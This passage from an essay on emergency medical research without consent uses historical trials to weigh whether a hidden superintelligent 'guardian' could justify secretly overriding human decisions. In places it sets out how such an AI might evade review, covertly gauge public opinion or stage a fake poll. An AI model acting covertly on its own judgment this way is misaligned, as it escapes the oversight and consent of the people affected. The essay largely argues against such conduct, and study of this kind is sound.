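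The FDA's later guidance gives Northfield's reading some support. It allows the exception for some trials against a treatment that works, such as one that might damage other organs. Kipnis and colleagues wanted such trials to go ahead only with consent. They warned that if "unsatisfactory" covers every treatment with risks and limitations, the condition excludes too few patients. They seem to have had the better case on this trial, since the patients were already in hospitals that had blood and the long delay applied to people in other circumstances.

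Northfield said in November 2004 that boards at 16 institutions had approved the trial and two others had not. The three critics later wrote that several boards had spotted the flaw, but could not confirm that anyone had formally reported it to the FDA or warned the other boards. The duty to pass on refusals is meant to ensure that such objections reach both.

By 30 days, 13.4% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme had died, compared with 9.6% of the control group. When patients are counted by the treatment they received, 46 of 349 died after PolyHeme and 36 of 365 died in the control group, according to Lepley, writing for Virginia Commonwealth University. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show the treatments were equally safe. A rough calculation from the percentages gives a range from about one fewer death per hundred patients on PolyHeme to about eight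 more. *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* (2023) recounts that the trial missed its target of showing PolyHeme was not materially worse than the control treatment, that the FDA refused to approve it in May 2009, and that Northfield filed for bankruptcy.

According to Northfield, the monitoring committee reviewed data from the first 500 patients and recommended completing the trial. This does not mean that the committee failed, because monitoring catches large harms much more reliably than small ones. A gap between 46% and 17% shows up quickly, but a gap between 13% and 10% is hard to tell from chance when all the patients are badly injured.

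Moore and colleagues still judged PolyHeme's balance of benefit and risk favourable for patients who need blood when none is available. One of the paper's authors, Steven Gould, was Northfield's chief executive during the trial. Ambulance crews and battlefield medics do need something better than saline, and Gould's involvement does not make the conclusion false, but it is a good reason to have someone else decide whether to approve the product.

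### Is the guardian experimenting or treating?

The guardian's advocate can make a strong case about benefit. Baxter had animal studies and a financial interest in its product. A superintelligence might predict the effects of its actions more reliably than any clinical trial could, and it would have no such financial interest. If it foresees that blocking a launch will save a hundred million lives, the expected benefit is far greater than any in emergency medicine, and insisting on a committee's approval seems absurd.

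But the guardian is either certain or uncertain that its plan will work. If it is uncertain, then like the diaspirin researchers, it is trying something unproven on people who have not agreed to it. Medicine allows that only with outside review, which the guardian cannot get while no one knows it exists.

The advocate might reply that uncertainty alone does not make something an experiment. A doctor who tries an unusual drug on a dying patient may only want to help her, and the guardian might not be studying anyone either. But the patient runs the same risk whether or not the doctor is doing research. Doctors meant well when they adopted the untested treatments that became standard in emergency care, but according to the FDA, controlled trials later showed that some were ineffective or harmful. A guardian that steers society for decades would also have to learn from its results to steer well,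 which makes it look much more like a researcher.

If the guardian is certain, it is closer to a doctor giving treatment, so the emergency treatment exception is the better model. But that exception covers standard care. A surgeon who removes a ruptured spleen can be confident because many surgeons have performed the operation openly and anyone can check how their patients fared. The guardian's confidence comes from evidence that only the guardian has examined.

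This is a smaller problem in the single rescue. Almost anyone who knew that the warning was false would want to stop the launch, and they would not need an advanced theory of society to see why. The guardian only has to be right that the warning is false, which it might establish by checking the sensors. The single rescue is therefore fairly close to emergency treatment, though a doctor would also have to tell the patient afterwards.

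Standing guidance is different because no one can observe what would have happened without it. Suppose the guardian moves research money from cancer to crop diseases, and thirty years later there are fewer famines and more deaths from cancer. It may have a good estimate of how many lives the change saved, but it cannot be as certain as a surgeon is about a ruptured spleen, so it would be experimenting most of the time.

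### Benefit to humanity and benefit to each person

Read as moral conditions, the requirements on benefit and review give these verdicts.

| Condition | Single rescue | Standing guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People's lives are in danger | Met as written | Not met, except in occasional emergencies |
| Available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Met in purpose only | Not met |
| Evidence supports the plan and the risks are reasonable | Met in purpose only, if the guardian has strong evidence that the warning is false | Not met for most policies |
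| Prospect of direct benefit to each person | Met as written | Not met |
| Independent review and monitoring | Not met | Not met |

In the single rescue, the existing safeguards have already let a false warning through and only minutes remain, so the world is like a bleeding patient in an ambulance that carries only saline. In standing guidance, the alternative to the guardian is ordinary politics, which is more like the blood in the hospital. Politics is slow and sometimes disastrous, but it has also produced vaccination campaigns and peace treaties. An advocate who calls it "unsatisfactory" because a superintelligence could do better is using the word too broadly, in the way that worried Kipnis and his colleagues.

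The rule also requires a prospect of benefit for the individual subjects, so a benefit to humanity as a whole is not enough. This makes little difference when a launch order threatens nearly everyone, because the guardian saves the same people it acts for. Over decades of guidance, though, the total benefit can grow while many individuals lose. The cancer patients in the example above lose out for a benefit that goes mostly to people who would have gone hungry. Even if ten times as many people gain as lose, the cancer patients are in the same position as the civilians who may have waited for blood so that soldiers could have a better treatment.

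The advocate can point out that the rule requires only a *prospect* of benefit. A patient who draws the placebo gets nothing extra, but the trial is still fair to her because she had the same chance as everyone else. Similarly, the guardian could argue that its guidance improves everyone's chances in life, even though some people turn out to be unlucky. This is a good reply for policies whose losers nobody could have predicted. It does not help when the guardian can identify the losers from the start, and a superintelligence would be able to identify many of them. Nor does it justify policies that benefit people born a century from now, because the people whose lives the guardian is steering today will not be there to share the benefits.

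### Does a superintelligence need a reviewer?

Perhaps human researchers need reviewers only because the researchers are ignorant and biased. A superintelligence could find the flaws in its plans faster than any committee, and the committee's approval would mean little if its members could not follow the superintelligence's reasoning.

The diaspirin committee did useful work without knowing why the product was harmful. People could check a guardian in a similar way, by having it record its predictions and comparing them with what happened, but only if they knew it existed. If nobody had recorded who received the diaspirin product, the extra deaths would have looked like the result of the patients' injuries. Similarly, a country harmed by a hidden guardian would probably blame bad luck or its own politicians.

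Greater intelligence also does not remove the problem of judging one's own case. When the preliminary PolyHeme results showed more deaths among treated patients, Northfield said that most of the excess seemed to be among people who should not have been in the trial, according to FDAnews' *Deaths Reported Among Patients Given Northfield's Blood Substitute*. The gap in death rates was smaller among patients whose treatment had followed the protocol, at 11.1% against 9.3%. Northfield had also blamed two deaths in an earlier study on how patients' fluids were managed. Both explanations may have been correct, but the company had a strong interest in believing them.

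The guardian has no product to sell, but its power is at stake in any honest review, because a reviewer would have to ask whether it should be acting at all and whether its aims are good. If the guardian reviews itself, it must use those same aims to answer. For example, an AI that cares slightly too much about peace and slightly too little about freedom could look back over thirty years of guidance, find that there were no wars, and conclude that it had done well. A guardian with better aims might reach the same conclusion just as confidently, so people can't tell from a guardian's confidence which kind they have.

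The guardian could reveal itself to a small board sworn to secrecy. It could do this even to prepare for a single rescue, just as an IRB approves an emergency trial before the first patient arrives. This would be much better than no review, but the guardian would choose the members and control most of what they learned. A drug company may also set up its own monitoring committee, but the FDA can halt the trial even if the company objects. The board would need the same power over the guardian, including a way to stop it that the guardian could not disable.

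## Community consultation and public disclosure

The 1996 rule requires community consultation and public disclosure for emergency trials, so an IRB cannot approve one on expert evidence alone. These duties are a large part of the answer to the charge that emergency researchers secretly experiment on people. A hidden AI guardian will find them harder to meet than any other part of the rule.

### What the two duties involve

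Paragraph (a)(7)(i), in the text on eCFR, requires consultation with representatives of two communities: the one where the trial takes place and the one "from which the subjects will be drawn". Informing elected officials does not meet this requirement. Under the FDA's guidance, the first community is a place, such as the region a hospital serves, and the second is a group of people at risk. For a trial about serious car crashes, that group would include teenage boys, so the researchers should talk to high schools and parents as well as local civic groups. The FDA suggests identifying the group by checking the records of the last 50 to 100 patients who came in with the condition.

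Paragraphs (a)(7)(ii) and (iii) require public disclosure to the community of the trial's plans, risks and expected benefits before it starts, and of its results and the patients' demographic make-up afterwards. Unlike consultation, in which researchers have to listen, disclosure is one-way, but it should reach far more people. The FDA wants enough disclosure that one can reasonably assume the wider community knows about the trial, including that most patients will not give consent. A legal notice or a letter to specialists would not achieve that. The FDA recommends publishing the results within a year, good or bad, even if the trial stopped early, partly so that other researchers do not repeat an experiment on people who cannot consent to it.

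When the FDA was writing the rule, someone asked whether a community could veto a trial. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent 61 FR 51498 (continued)* answers that the IRB listens to the community's support and concerns and then makes the decision itself. The guidance does not treat consultation as consent, and it rejects the idea of "community consent", in which leaders agree to research on behalf of everyone they represent, although tribal governments keep any power they already have to refuse research in their territory.

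Objections can still change the outcome. A board may exclude a religious group that objects, or decide not to allow the trial in that community. Low attendance is harder to interpret. In 1996 the FDA said that if few people came to a meeting, the board might arrange another or conclude that the community did not find the research objectionable. The later guidance includes a warning that low attendance does not necessarily mean nobody objects.

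### Consulting about two sedatives

Doctors usually sedate critically ill patients before inserting a breathing tube, often with ketamine or etomidate. Both drugs have been in use for decades, and the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice for Intubation (RSI) compared them in 2,365 patients at six US hospitals between April 2022 and August 2025. Few researchers have published a detailed account of how they consulted people about a trial, but Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026) describe each step in *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*.

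The researchers began in 2020 with two panels, one of patients and other community members and one of clinicians. Such panels have 8 to 12 people, whom the researchers pay as experts for a two-hour session. The patients recommended social media over television and radio. The coordinating centre at Vanderbilt University then listed activities from which each hospital had to carry out at least four kinds of consultation and four kinds of disclosure. Vanderbilt took a year to complete its own, and the other five hospitals did theirs between September 2023 and June 2024.

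Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. About 96% agreed that the trial was important, and 92% "agreed with or were indifferent to" doing it without consent. The second figure is hard to interpret because it combines people who approved with people who were indifferent. The researchers also invited more than 200 local groups to meetings. Nine town halls drew 156 people, and nine panels drew 82.

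The meetings brought out concerns that a survey would probably have missed. At a panel for Black and African American residents, participants brought up the history of research misconduct against their communities and said the team should work to build trust. People at the town halls wanted patients to find out quickly that they were in the trial. The researchers revised their leaflets and changed how they trained staff to approach families, but they did not keep track of the changes, so it is hard to tell how much difference the consultation made.

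Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram got 1.2 million views for $8,291. The trial's website had 16,635 visitors in six months. Press releases from all six hospitals led to only two newspaper articles and one television item. A view is weak evidence that anyone learned anything. At one hospital, 532 of the 121,752 people who saw the advertisement clicked on it.

Consultation and disclosure together took an average of 139 hours of staff time per hospital, counting both research staff and lead investigators, and cost about $18,822. The time ranged from 63 to 261 hours. These figures are estimates that staff made afterwards, and they leave out the coordinating centre's substantial work. Even so, the cost was well below the $50,000 to $60,000 per hospital reported for some earlier trials.

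### One campaign for 52 hospitals

The TAP trial is testing a concentrate of clotting factors in injured patients who are likely to need a large blood transfusion. Its consultation was much bigger than RSI's, and one centre at the University of Alabama at Birmingham ran it for every US hospital in the trial. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial* (Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first 52 hospitals to finish.

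The centre usually aimed its advertisements at people within 50 miles of each hospital, and they reached 11.8 million people. Each hospital had its own website and held at least four online meetings, which typically drew 38 people in total. The main page of a typical hospital's site had about 2,900 views, while the page explaining research without consent had nine views. Only four people across all 52 areas asked to opt out, which could mean that almost nobody minded or that almost nobody had read far enough to know they could opt out.

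The surveys suggest many people had doubts. Of 17,206 respondents, 60.6% said they would want to be in the trial if they were badly injured and could not consent, 15.2% said they would not, and 21.1% did not know. Yet 88.0% thought the study should take place in their community. The central review board approved all 52 hospitals.

The most common reason for concern, chosen by 38.2%, was that patients should not lose the right to consent for themselves. Stephens and colleagues think this shows either that people had not understood the question or that it was badly worded, since it had already said that the patient could not consent. But people may have understood it and meant that nobody should enrol a patient who cannot consent, which is also the position of the Nuremberg Code. If so, Stephens and colleagues mistook an objection to the whole practice for a misunderstanding.

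### Why the answer depends on the question

The largest collection of such surveys comes from FDA files. Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) reviewed 15,958 pages of these files for *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* and found surveys from 27 trials, with 42,448 respondents. They sorted the survey questions into four types.

| What the survey asked about | Approved |
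|---|---|
| The exception from consent in principle | 58.4% |
| Enrolling a member of the respondent's family | 68.6% |
| Enrolling the respondent | 73.0% |
| Running the trial in the respondent's community | 86.5% |

A researcher who wants to show that the public supports a trial can therefore gain 28 percentage points by asking about the community instead of the principle. Part of the gap may arise because the surveys asked different questions about different trials. But the same pattern appeared before most of these data were collected. In *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, Lecouturier, Rodgers and colleagues (2008) reviewed earlier surveys and found that about half of respondents typically rejected research without consent in general, although more than half would take part themselves.

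One suggested explanation is that people hesitate to decide for others. As Feldman and colleagues point out, this does not explain why so many more people approve of a trial in their community than of the principle, because both answers affect other people. The questions also differ in emphasis. A question about the principle focuses on the missing consent and mentions no benefit, whereas a question about a particular trial includes a treatment that might save the respondent's life. TAP's question about whether "this study should be done in your community" did not mention consent, although its question about the respondent's own enrolment did.

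Small changes in wording may also affect people's answers. Some surveys asked whether people would "want" to be in a study, and others whether they would "be okay with being included". A person could say no to the first and yes to the second. Some trials used different wording at different hospitals. In one survey that Lecouturier and colleagues reviewed, 75% of people said they would take part without consent in a study with minimal risk, but only 50% would if the risk was greater.

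A board cannot treat any of these percentages as a patient's consent. Suppose a trial enrols 1,000 unconscious patients whose views match those of the people who answered the question about their own enrolment. About 730 would have agreed, just under 160 would have refused, and a little over 110 would have been neutral or given no answer. The trial enrols the 270 who would not have agreed anyway, because nobody in the ambulance can tell which patients they are. An approval rate of 73% may be a good reason to let the trial go ahead, but some of the patients enrolled would still have refused.

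### Who answers and who ends up in the trial

The patients in these trials also differ from the people who answer the surveys. According to the enrolment data that Feldman and colleagues cite, African Americans made up 29.3% of the US patients whose race the trials recorded. They made up only 16.7% of US survey respondents and 13.4% of the US population. Men made up 65.6% of patients and 42.9% of respondents.

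Groups of respondents with more African Americans or more men tended to approve less. For every ten-point rise in the share of African Americans in a group, the odds of approving the exception in principle were about 30% lower. When respondents were asked about their own enrolment, the odds of approval were 16% lower for every ten-point rise in the share of men, while the link with race was weaker and could have been chance. Because these comparisons are between groups, they do not show how any individual would answer, but they suggest that the estimate of 270 in every 1,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

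The figures do not show that researchers single out African American patients. Feldman and colleagues suggest that people who have cardiac arrests, severe bleeding or head injuries may differ in demographic makeup from the people who live near the hospital. Requiring consent can also be unfair to minority patients, as it was in the pilot studies of cooling after head injury. The exception lets these patients share in the possible benefits of a trial, but they also bear a disproportionate share of its risks and have too little say in it.

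In 1996 someone warned the FDA that if poor or minority patients were unlikely to agree to research, they would be left out of it and share neither its burdens nor its benefits. The FDA answered that respecting a group's unwillingness lets the community express its views. That is reasonable only if the researchers have asked the group. In many trials, survey teams did approach African American organisations. Some teams adjusted their results to match the share of men in the general population, but none adjusted for race. Feldman and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the answers of people who resemble the likely patients. This would be easy and would probably lower the approval rates that boards see.

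### The case against so much consultation

Consultation delays trials, and patients continue to receive the worse treatment until a trial shows which one it is. Casey, Semler and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent* by comparing RSI with PREOXI, a trial from the same research network. PREOXI tested two ways of giving patients oxygen before doctors inserted a breathing tube: an ordinary oxygen mask, and noninvasive ventilation, in which a machine pushes air through a tight-fitting mask. It ran under the minimal-risk waiver, which did not require consultation. For RSI, the FDA recommended the full exception, even though both drugs were already in common use.

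| | PREOXI | RSI |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Minimal-risk waiver | Exception from informed consent |
| Patients | 1,301 | 2,365 |
| Hospital sites | 24 | 6 |
| Protocol to first patient | About 6 months | 3 years and 9 months |
| Protocol to last patient | About 2 years | About 7 years |
| Approximate cost per patient | $1,000 | $4,000 |

In PREOXI, noninvasive ventilation halved the risk of dangerously low oxygen and seemed to prevent some cardiac arrests. Casey and colleagues estimate that using it everywhere in the United States could prevent up to 40,000 cardiac arrests a year, so a six-year delay might have led to nearly a quarter of a million preventable arrests. Small and rural hospitals in the network could not join RSI because it required research staff around the clock.

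The estimate of a quarter of a million is an upper limit, because it assumes every hospital would have switched at once. Some of the paper's authors, including Casey, also worked on RSI and know its frustrations first hand. But the basic point is right. Patients who suffer because a trial is late are as real as those in it, and nobody consults them about the delay.

It is less clear that consultation caused most of the delay. RSI's researchers finished their protocol in July 2018, but got money for the first hospital only in August 2020 and for the other five only in November 2023. Casey and colleagues blame the exception for making the trial so expensive that it needed two grants. However, consultation and disclosure cost the six hospitals about $113,000 in total, slightly more than 1% of a budget of roughly $9 million. Even if the coordinating centre spent several times as much, most of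 the money went elsewhere. Round-the-clock research staff, a separate FDA application and more patients are more likely explanations for the expense.

The authors would prefer to run more trials like RSI under the minimal-risk waiver. If a patient would get ketamine from one doctor and etomidate from another, and neither doctor has good evidence for the choice, assigning the drug at random hardly changes her risk. Critics can point to 2014 draft guidance from the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research for HHS. The draft counts the risks of the treatments being compared as risks of the research, even if both treatments are standard. The office never finalised it. Some review boards think that no randomised trial can qualify as minimal risk, while others have approved very large ones. In 2023, randomised trials under the waiver enrolled more than a million US patients.

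The argument for the waiver depends on the doctor's choice being arbitrary. If a doctor has a good reason to give a patient ketamine, the trial could make her worse off by assigning etomidate. A 2024 workshop at the US National Institutes of Health therefore proposed that doctors in such trials should always be free to overrule the assignment. It also proposed limiting the waiver to choices that doctors do not normally discuss with patients and that a reasonable patient would have no meaningful preference about. Most patients probably do not mind which of two sedatives they get, so RSI looks like a good candidate for the waiver.

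*The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (2024) argues that when researchers do not obtain consent, consultation is another way to show respect for the people they will enrol. It also makes researchers justify the study publicly, in words that people outside medicine can follow. The paper adds that consultation is worth more when it is substantive rather than performative. *A Formative Qualitative Study on the Acceptability of Deferred Consent*, on emergency research in Malawi, also endorses the view that involving a community matters in itself, not only as a means of getting research done.

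This reply explains why a researcher should not skip consultation just because she can predict what people will say. A husband who correctly guesses that his wife will agree to move abroad should still ask her before he sells the house. The reply does not show that every trial needs nine town halls. A few honest meetings may show more respect than a million advertisements, and the FDA already lets boards ask for less when a trial compares well-known products.

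### Can a hidden guardian consult anyone?

The guardian cannot meet these duties as written, because it cannot announce itself and stay hidden. Its advocate can still argue that it would serve the purpose of these duties better than researchers do. Surveys miss many of the people most at risk, their results vary widely with the wording, and hardly anyone reads the page that explains the exception. A superintelligence that had studied what billions of people say and do might know far more about their wishes, including those of people who never fill in a survey. If the purpose of consultation is to inform a decision, the guardian would be better informed than any decision-maker before it.

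The guardian might also avoid the duties to consult and disclose by claiming the minimal-risk waiver, on the ground that its guidance is no riskier than ordinary politics. The workshop's criteria count against that claim. People have strong preferences about who governs them, which they express in elections, so ongoing guidance is very different from a choice between two sedatives. Blocking a nuclear launch is also not a minor intervention.

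In 1996, some people told the FDA that publishing the plans for a trial would give away confidential information, and one called this an unconstitutional taking of property. The FDA replied that a company gives up some secrecy when it chooses to use the exception, and can keep its secrets by not using it. The guardian faces the same choice between secrecy and permission to act without asking people, because the rule gives that permission only to those who are open about what they are doing.

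There are two ways in which the guardian might try to consult people without revealing itself.

The guardian could learn people's preferences without asking, from their messages, votes and arguments with friends. Suppose it is considering whether to move research money from cancer to crop diseases. It could find out how much people fear each, what they would give up to avoid it, and which groups feel that governments always ignore them. This would avoid some of the problems that Feldman and colleagues found, because the guardian could give proper weight to the people its policy would affect most.

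But people may have no settled view for the guardian to predict. If approval can range from 58% to 86% depending on the question, then the guardian's prediction of what people think about a hidden guardian depends on which question it chooses. Many would form an opinion only after hearing the reasons and arguing about them. Nobody would know about the guardian, so nobody could object. It would also be searching through people's private lives to make up for not asking them, and many would want a say in that too.

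The other substitute is to poll people about a guardian they believe is fictional. The guardian might secretly arrange for a popular film about an AI that prevents wars without telling anyone, and then for a survey asking viewers whether they would want to live in that world. This is closer to real consultation because viewers could argue about the idea for months and raise problems the guardian had not considered, as the panel of Black and African American residents did for RSI. Viewers might ask what happens to a country whose interests conflict with the AI's idea of peace.

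The poll conceals the most important fact, which is that the guardian is real. The FDA expects researchers to state clearly that they will enrol most patients without consent. People who answered the RSI survey knew that the trial was real and that they or their relatives might end up in it. Viewers of a film have no such reason to take the question seriously, or to protest if they dislike the idea. The guardian would also choose the wording and interpret the answers, and there would be no IRB to notice that it had asked whether people would "be okay with" a guardian when it should have asked whether they approved of one.

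| Purpose of consultation and disclosure | Reading preferences unasked | Polling about a "fictional" guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what people want and fear | Served, where they already have a view | Partly served |
| Hearing objections nobody had thought of | Served only if people have already voiced them | Served |
| Justifying the plan publicly | Not served | Partly served, since people hear the reasons but think the plan is imaginary |
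| Warning people, so that they can object in time | Not served | Not served |
| Reporting results that others can check | Not served | Not served |

The poll would be most useful if people rejected the idea. If 80% said they would hate to live under a hidden guardian, even a wise and kind one, a guardian that cared about their wishes would have a strong reason to stop or to reveal itself. An 80% vote in favour would justify much less, because it would be weaker than the approval rates for emergency trials, which concern real trials and still do not count as consent.

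In the single rescue, the guardian does not meet the duty to consult or the duty to disclose its plans beforehand. This counts against it less than it would against a researcher, because the rescue resembles emergency treatment, and no one expects a surgeon to consult the community before removing a ruptured spleen. But the comparison is limited, because everyone knows that surgeons treat unconscious people, and voters can change the law if they dislike it. Once the danger has passed, the guardian could at least leak that a faulty warning system had nearly started a war, so that engineers could repair it. This would serve one purpose of publishing results. The guardian would still not meet the duty to disclose what it had done, because people would not know that an AI had blocked the order.

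In standing guidance, the guardian meets none of the three duties and doesn't serve their purposes either. Researchers consult people once because a trial tests one treatment for a few years. Over three decades, the guardian would make thousands of decisions affecting different groups, and each group would have had something to say about its own case. The guardian most needs to hear from the cancer patients who lose research money, since they are the equivalent of the people at risk in a trial. They might accept the change if someone explained how many people would otherwise go hungry. They might also point out that a rich country could pay for both kinds of research, which the guardian would never hear if it only asked how they felt about a film.

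## Refusal, later notification and withdrawal

Researchers learn what a group thinks from community consultation, but it does not give individuals a way to opt out of a trial. A patient may have three chances to do so. She can refuse before she falls ill, a relative can object while she is unconscious, and she can leave the trial once she learns she is in it.

### Refusing in advance

Between 2007 and 2009, one site of a US cardiac arrest trial offered a "NO STUDY" bracelet to anyone who did not want to take part, and mentioned the bracelet in all its publicity. *Why persons choose to opt out of an exception from informed consent* (2013) reports that 50 people asked for 60 bracelets. Of the 46 who answered a survey, 70% agreed that emergency research was important, but 87% objected to any research without consent. Better information might have changed the minds of some who misunderstood the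 protocol, but it would not have resolved the main objection, which was to the lack of consent.

A bracelet works only if people hear about the trial, think it might concern them and wear the bracelet for years. A British trial manager quoted in *Unpacking the 'black box of horrendousness'* described setting up an opt-out register for a cardiac arrest trial because an ethics committee wanted one. Nobody asked to join. The manager thought the advice misguided, since paramedics would have to stop and check a list of names during a cardiac arrest. A bracelet is quicker to check, and the public seems to want some way to refuse beforehand. Lecouturier and colleagues mention a community consultation in which people raised the need for one.

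Low demand for bracelets is weak evidence of how many people would refuse. The Prehospital Air Medical Plasma (PAMPer) trial gave plasma to badly injured patients during air transport to hospital between 2014 and 2017. For *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey on exception from informed consent* (2020), Campwala, Guyette and colleagues interviewed by telephone 36 patients enrolled without consent at the Pittsburgh site and 57 relatives who had acted for patients enrolled there. None of the 93 had heard of the trial through its public disclosure, and none knew they could have asked for a bracelet. Eight (8.6%) said they would have opted out.

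The PAMPer researchers publicised the trial through radio, newspapers, random telephone calls, flyers and YouTube in 2012 and 2013, before enrolment began. The interviews took place in 2019, so some people may have seen an advertisement and forgotten it. Forgetting would do little to justify the opt-out, because people who no longer remembered the bracelet couldn't ask for one either.

### A relative's objection

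The 1996 rule also gives a role to relatives who have no legal power to consent. Under paragraph (a)(7)(v) in the eCFR text, if consent is not feasible and no legally authorized representative is reasonably available, the researcher must, "if feasible", try to reach another family member within the therapeutic window and ask whether he or she objects to the patient's participation. The researcher must report these efforts to the IRB.

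Asking relatives whether they object demands less of them than asking for their consent. Suppose a man is unconscious after a crash and the researcher reaches his sister by phone. She has two minutes and knows nothing about the drug, so she could hardly give informed consent. But she may know that her brother has always said he would never take part in an experiment. If she says so, he is kept out of the trial, but if she has no view, he can be enrolled.

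The FEAST trial compared three ways of giving fluids to severely ill children in six African hospitals. *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children in a multi-centre phase III trial* (Maitland, Molyneux and colleagues, 2011) describes what staff did when a child was critically ill or the parents were too distressed for a full discussion. They explained the trial briefly, asked for spoken assent, and came back for written consent when the child was more stable. Some parents refused, which reassured the researchers that at least some parents understood they had a choice. The researchers also worried that staff would use the shorter process because it was easier, so they recorded the reason each time.

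*Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III*, a paper on a trial in newborn babies, argues that a quick chance to opt out is better than deferred consent when the treatments are already in common use, because parents get a say before anything happens. Yet the trial's centres enrolled only 16 of 1,601 babies through the opt-out method, and almost a third by deferred consent. Although a brief explanation beforehand leaves out a great deal, it lets parents prevent the treatment, which they can no longer do when they get even the most careful explanation a week later.

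### Telling people afterwards

Paragraph (b) requires researchers to tell someone about the enrolment at the earliest feasible opportunity. If they tell a relative first and the patient then improves, they must tell the patient too.

Notification at the earliest feasible opportunity can still come weeks later. *Notification practices vary for emergency research; few participants withdraw*, by Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues, covers 35,442 patients in five trials. The median time before notification ranged from 6 to 28 days for cardiac arrest and from 0 to 36 days for injuries, and review boards had interpreted the duty differently. Waiting can be reasonable, because a patient may be confused and a family in shock. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent in a pilot study* describes a trial of an estrogen infusion for injured patients. The team waited until someone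 could reasonably understand the information, which took 6.55 days on average and 51 at the longest. But an infusion given in the first hour is over by then, so the patient can refuse only further follow-up.

There is still reason to inform a patient who was enrolled without her consent. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* argues that people who contribute to a study have reason to understand what they contributed to. It also notes that review boards think about the target population in general when they waive consent, so they may miss a particular patient's concern.

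If the patient dies before anyone reaches the family, the US rule still requires researchers to inform the family if feasible. Other countries vary. In *Systematic analysis of approaches used in cardiac arrest trials to inform relatives*, Pocock, Dove and colleagues (2024) obtained answers about 64 trials around the world. Researchers told the relatives of patients who died in 28 trials, told them nothing in 25, and relied on general notices such as posters in waiting rooms in 11. The usual reason for not telling relatives was that nothing required it, though 12 teams also thought it would be inappropriate.

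None of the teams that told relatives about the trial reported complaints from them. Most of the teams that didn't tell relatives also reported no concerns, but that is much weaker evidence, because relatives who don't know about a trial can't complain about it.

The FEAST researchers had approval not to seek written consent from bereaved parents. They argued that these parents had already given spoken assent and could ask for more information, that the full consent process might lead them to blame themselves, and that the researchers and ethics committees were responsible for the trial's safety. The concern about self-blame was humane. But in the trial's main results, published later in 2011, about 10.5% of children given rapid infusions of fluid had died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those not given them. Some of the parents whom the researchers hoped to spare had therefore lost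 a child partly because of the treatment. This makes the news more painful, but it also strengthens the parents' claim to be told.

### Deferred consent in Canada, Europe and the Declaration of Helsinki

US researchers must tell patients about the trial and let them leave. Canada's national policy on research with people, *TCPS 2* (2022), requires researchers to ask for consent to continue (article 3.8), as does the European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation (article 35). The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics revised in 2024, has a similar requirement.

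| | Refusal before enrolment | Limit on risk | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule | A relative may object | Reasonable, given the condition and the alternatives | Inform, and allow the patient to leave |
| Canada, article 3.8 | No relevant prior directive is known | No more than effective standard care, or clearly justified by possible direct benefit | Seek consent to continue |
| EU, article 35 | The investigator knows of no earlier objection | Minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment | Seek consent to continue, without undue delay |
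| Helsinki, 2024 | Not covered in the paragraph on emergencies | Covered by its general rules on risk | Obtain consent to remain as soon as possible |

The European limit on risk is the strictest. A board applying it would probably have struggled to approve the diaspirin trial, which tested a new blood substitute against saline. EU rules also explicitly require that a patient who declines to continue be told that he can object to the use of data already collected.

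The University of Alberta's *Deferred Consent Guidelines and Template* (2023) calls the Canadian procedure "deferred consent". Article 3.8 requires consent to continue in the project and to any later tests. The name is misleading because it suggests that the patient eventually agrees to what happened in the ambulance. She can agree to a follow-up scan and still think that nobody should have enrolled her.

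Whether silence counts as consent affects how many patients stay in a study. Suppose researchers contact 100 patients, of whom 60 agree to continue, 5 refuse and 35 never reply. Under the US rule, 95 can stay in, but under a rule requiring explicit consent, only 60 can. Studies often fail to obtain later consent from every patient. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research in Patients* (El-Menyar, Khan and Al-Thani, 2026) cites a study in Qatar that enrolled 163 injured patients through deferred or next-of-kin consent. Of these, 106 (65%) later completed their own consent. The other 57 did not necessarily object, since some patients die or never recover enough to decide.

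Patients who do badly are also less likely to consent. In a US cardiac arrest trial that sought consent for outcome data, Salzman, Frascone and colleagues (2015), in *The association of health status and providing consent to continued participation*, found that the odds of obtaining consent were more than seven times higher for patients who survived with good brain function, with a plausible range from about 2 to 26. If researchers exclude the data of everyone who has not agreed, they lose more bad outcomes than good ones, which can make a harmful treatment look safer than it is. Salzman and colleagues want access to routine survival data whatever the patient decides. *Mechanical versus manual chest compressions in the treatment of in-hospital cardiac arrest* describes a milder solution, used in a British trial, that lets survivors choose between full follow-up, the use of their routine records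 alone, and no further involvement.

### Why so few people leave

Patients rarely withdraw from emergency trials that enroll people without consent. *A Systematic Review Of The Food And Drug Administration's 'Exception From Informed Consent' Pathway* (Feldman, Hey and Kesselheim, 2018) covered 41 trials with 46,964 patients, 96% of whom were enrolled without consent. Fewer than 1% withdrew before their trial's main outcome was measured.

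One encouraging explanation for low withdrawal rates is that nearly everyone approves of having been enrolled. In the PAMPer survey, 90.3% of respondents were glad that they or their relative had been in the trial, 88.2% agreed with enrolment without consent in their own case, and 81.7% agreed with it for the trial as a whole. Sugarman found the low withdrawal rates in his five trials comforting.

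But some patients never get a real chance to leave. In those five trials, 7.7% of injured patients withdrew, compared with 0.3% of cardiac arrest patients. Far more cardiac arrest patients die, which may explain the difference, although they may also be more grateful. If a trial enrols 1,000 people, 900 die before anyone tells them about it, and three of the survivors leave, the withdrawal rate is 0.3% of everyone enrolled but 3% of those who could have chosen to leave. Even survivors may see little point in leaving a trial whose treatment ended weeks ago, and some don't remember being enrolled, including almost half of the PAMPer respondents.

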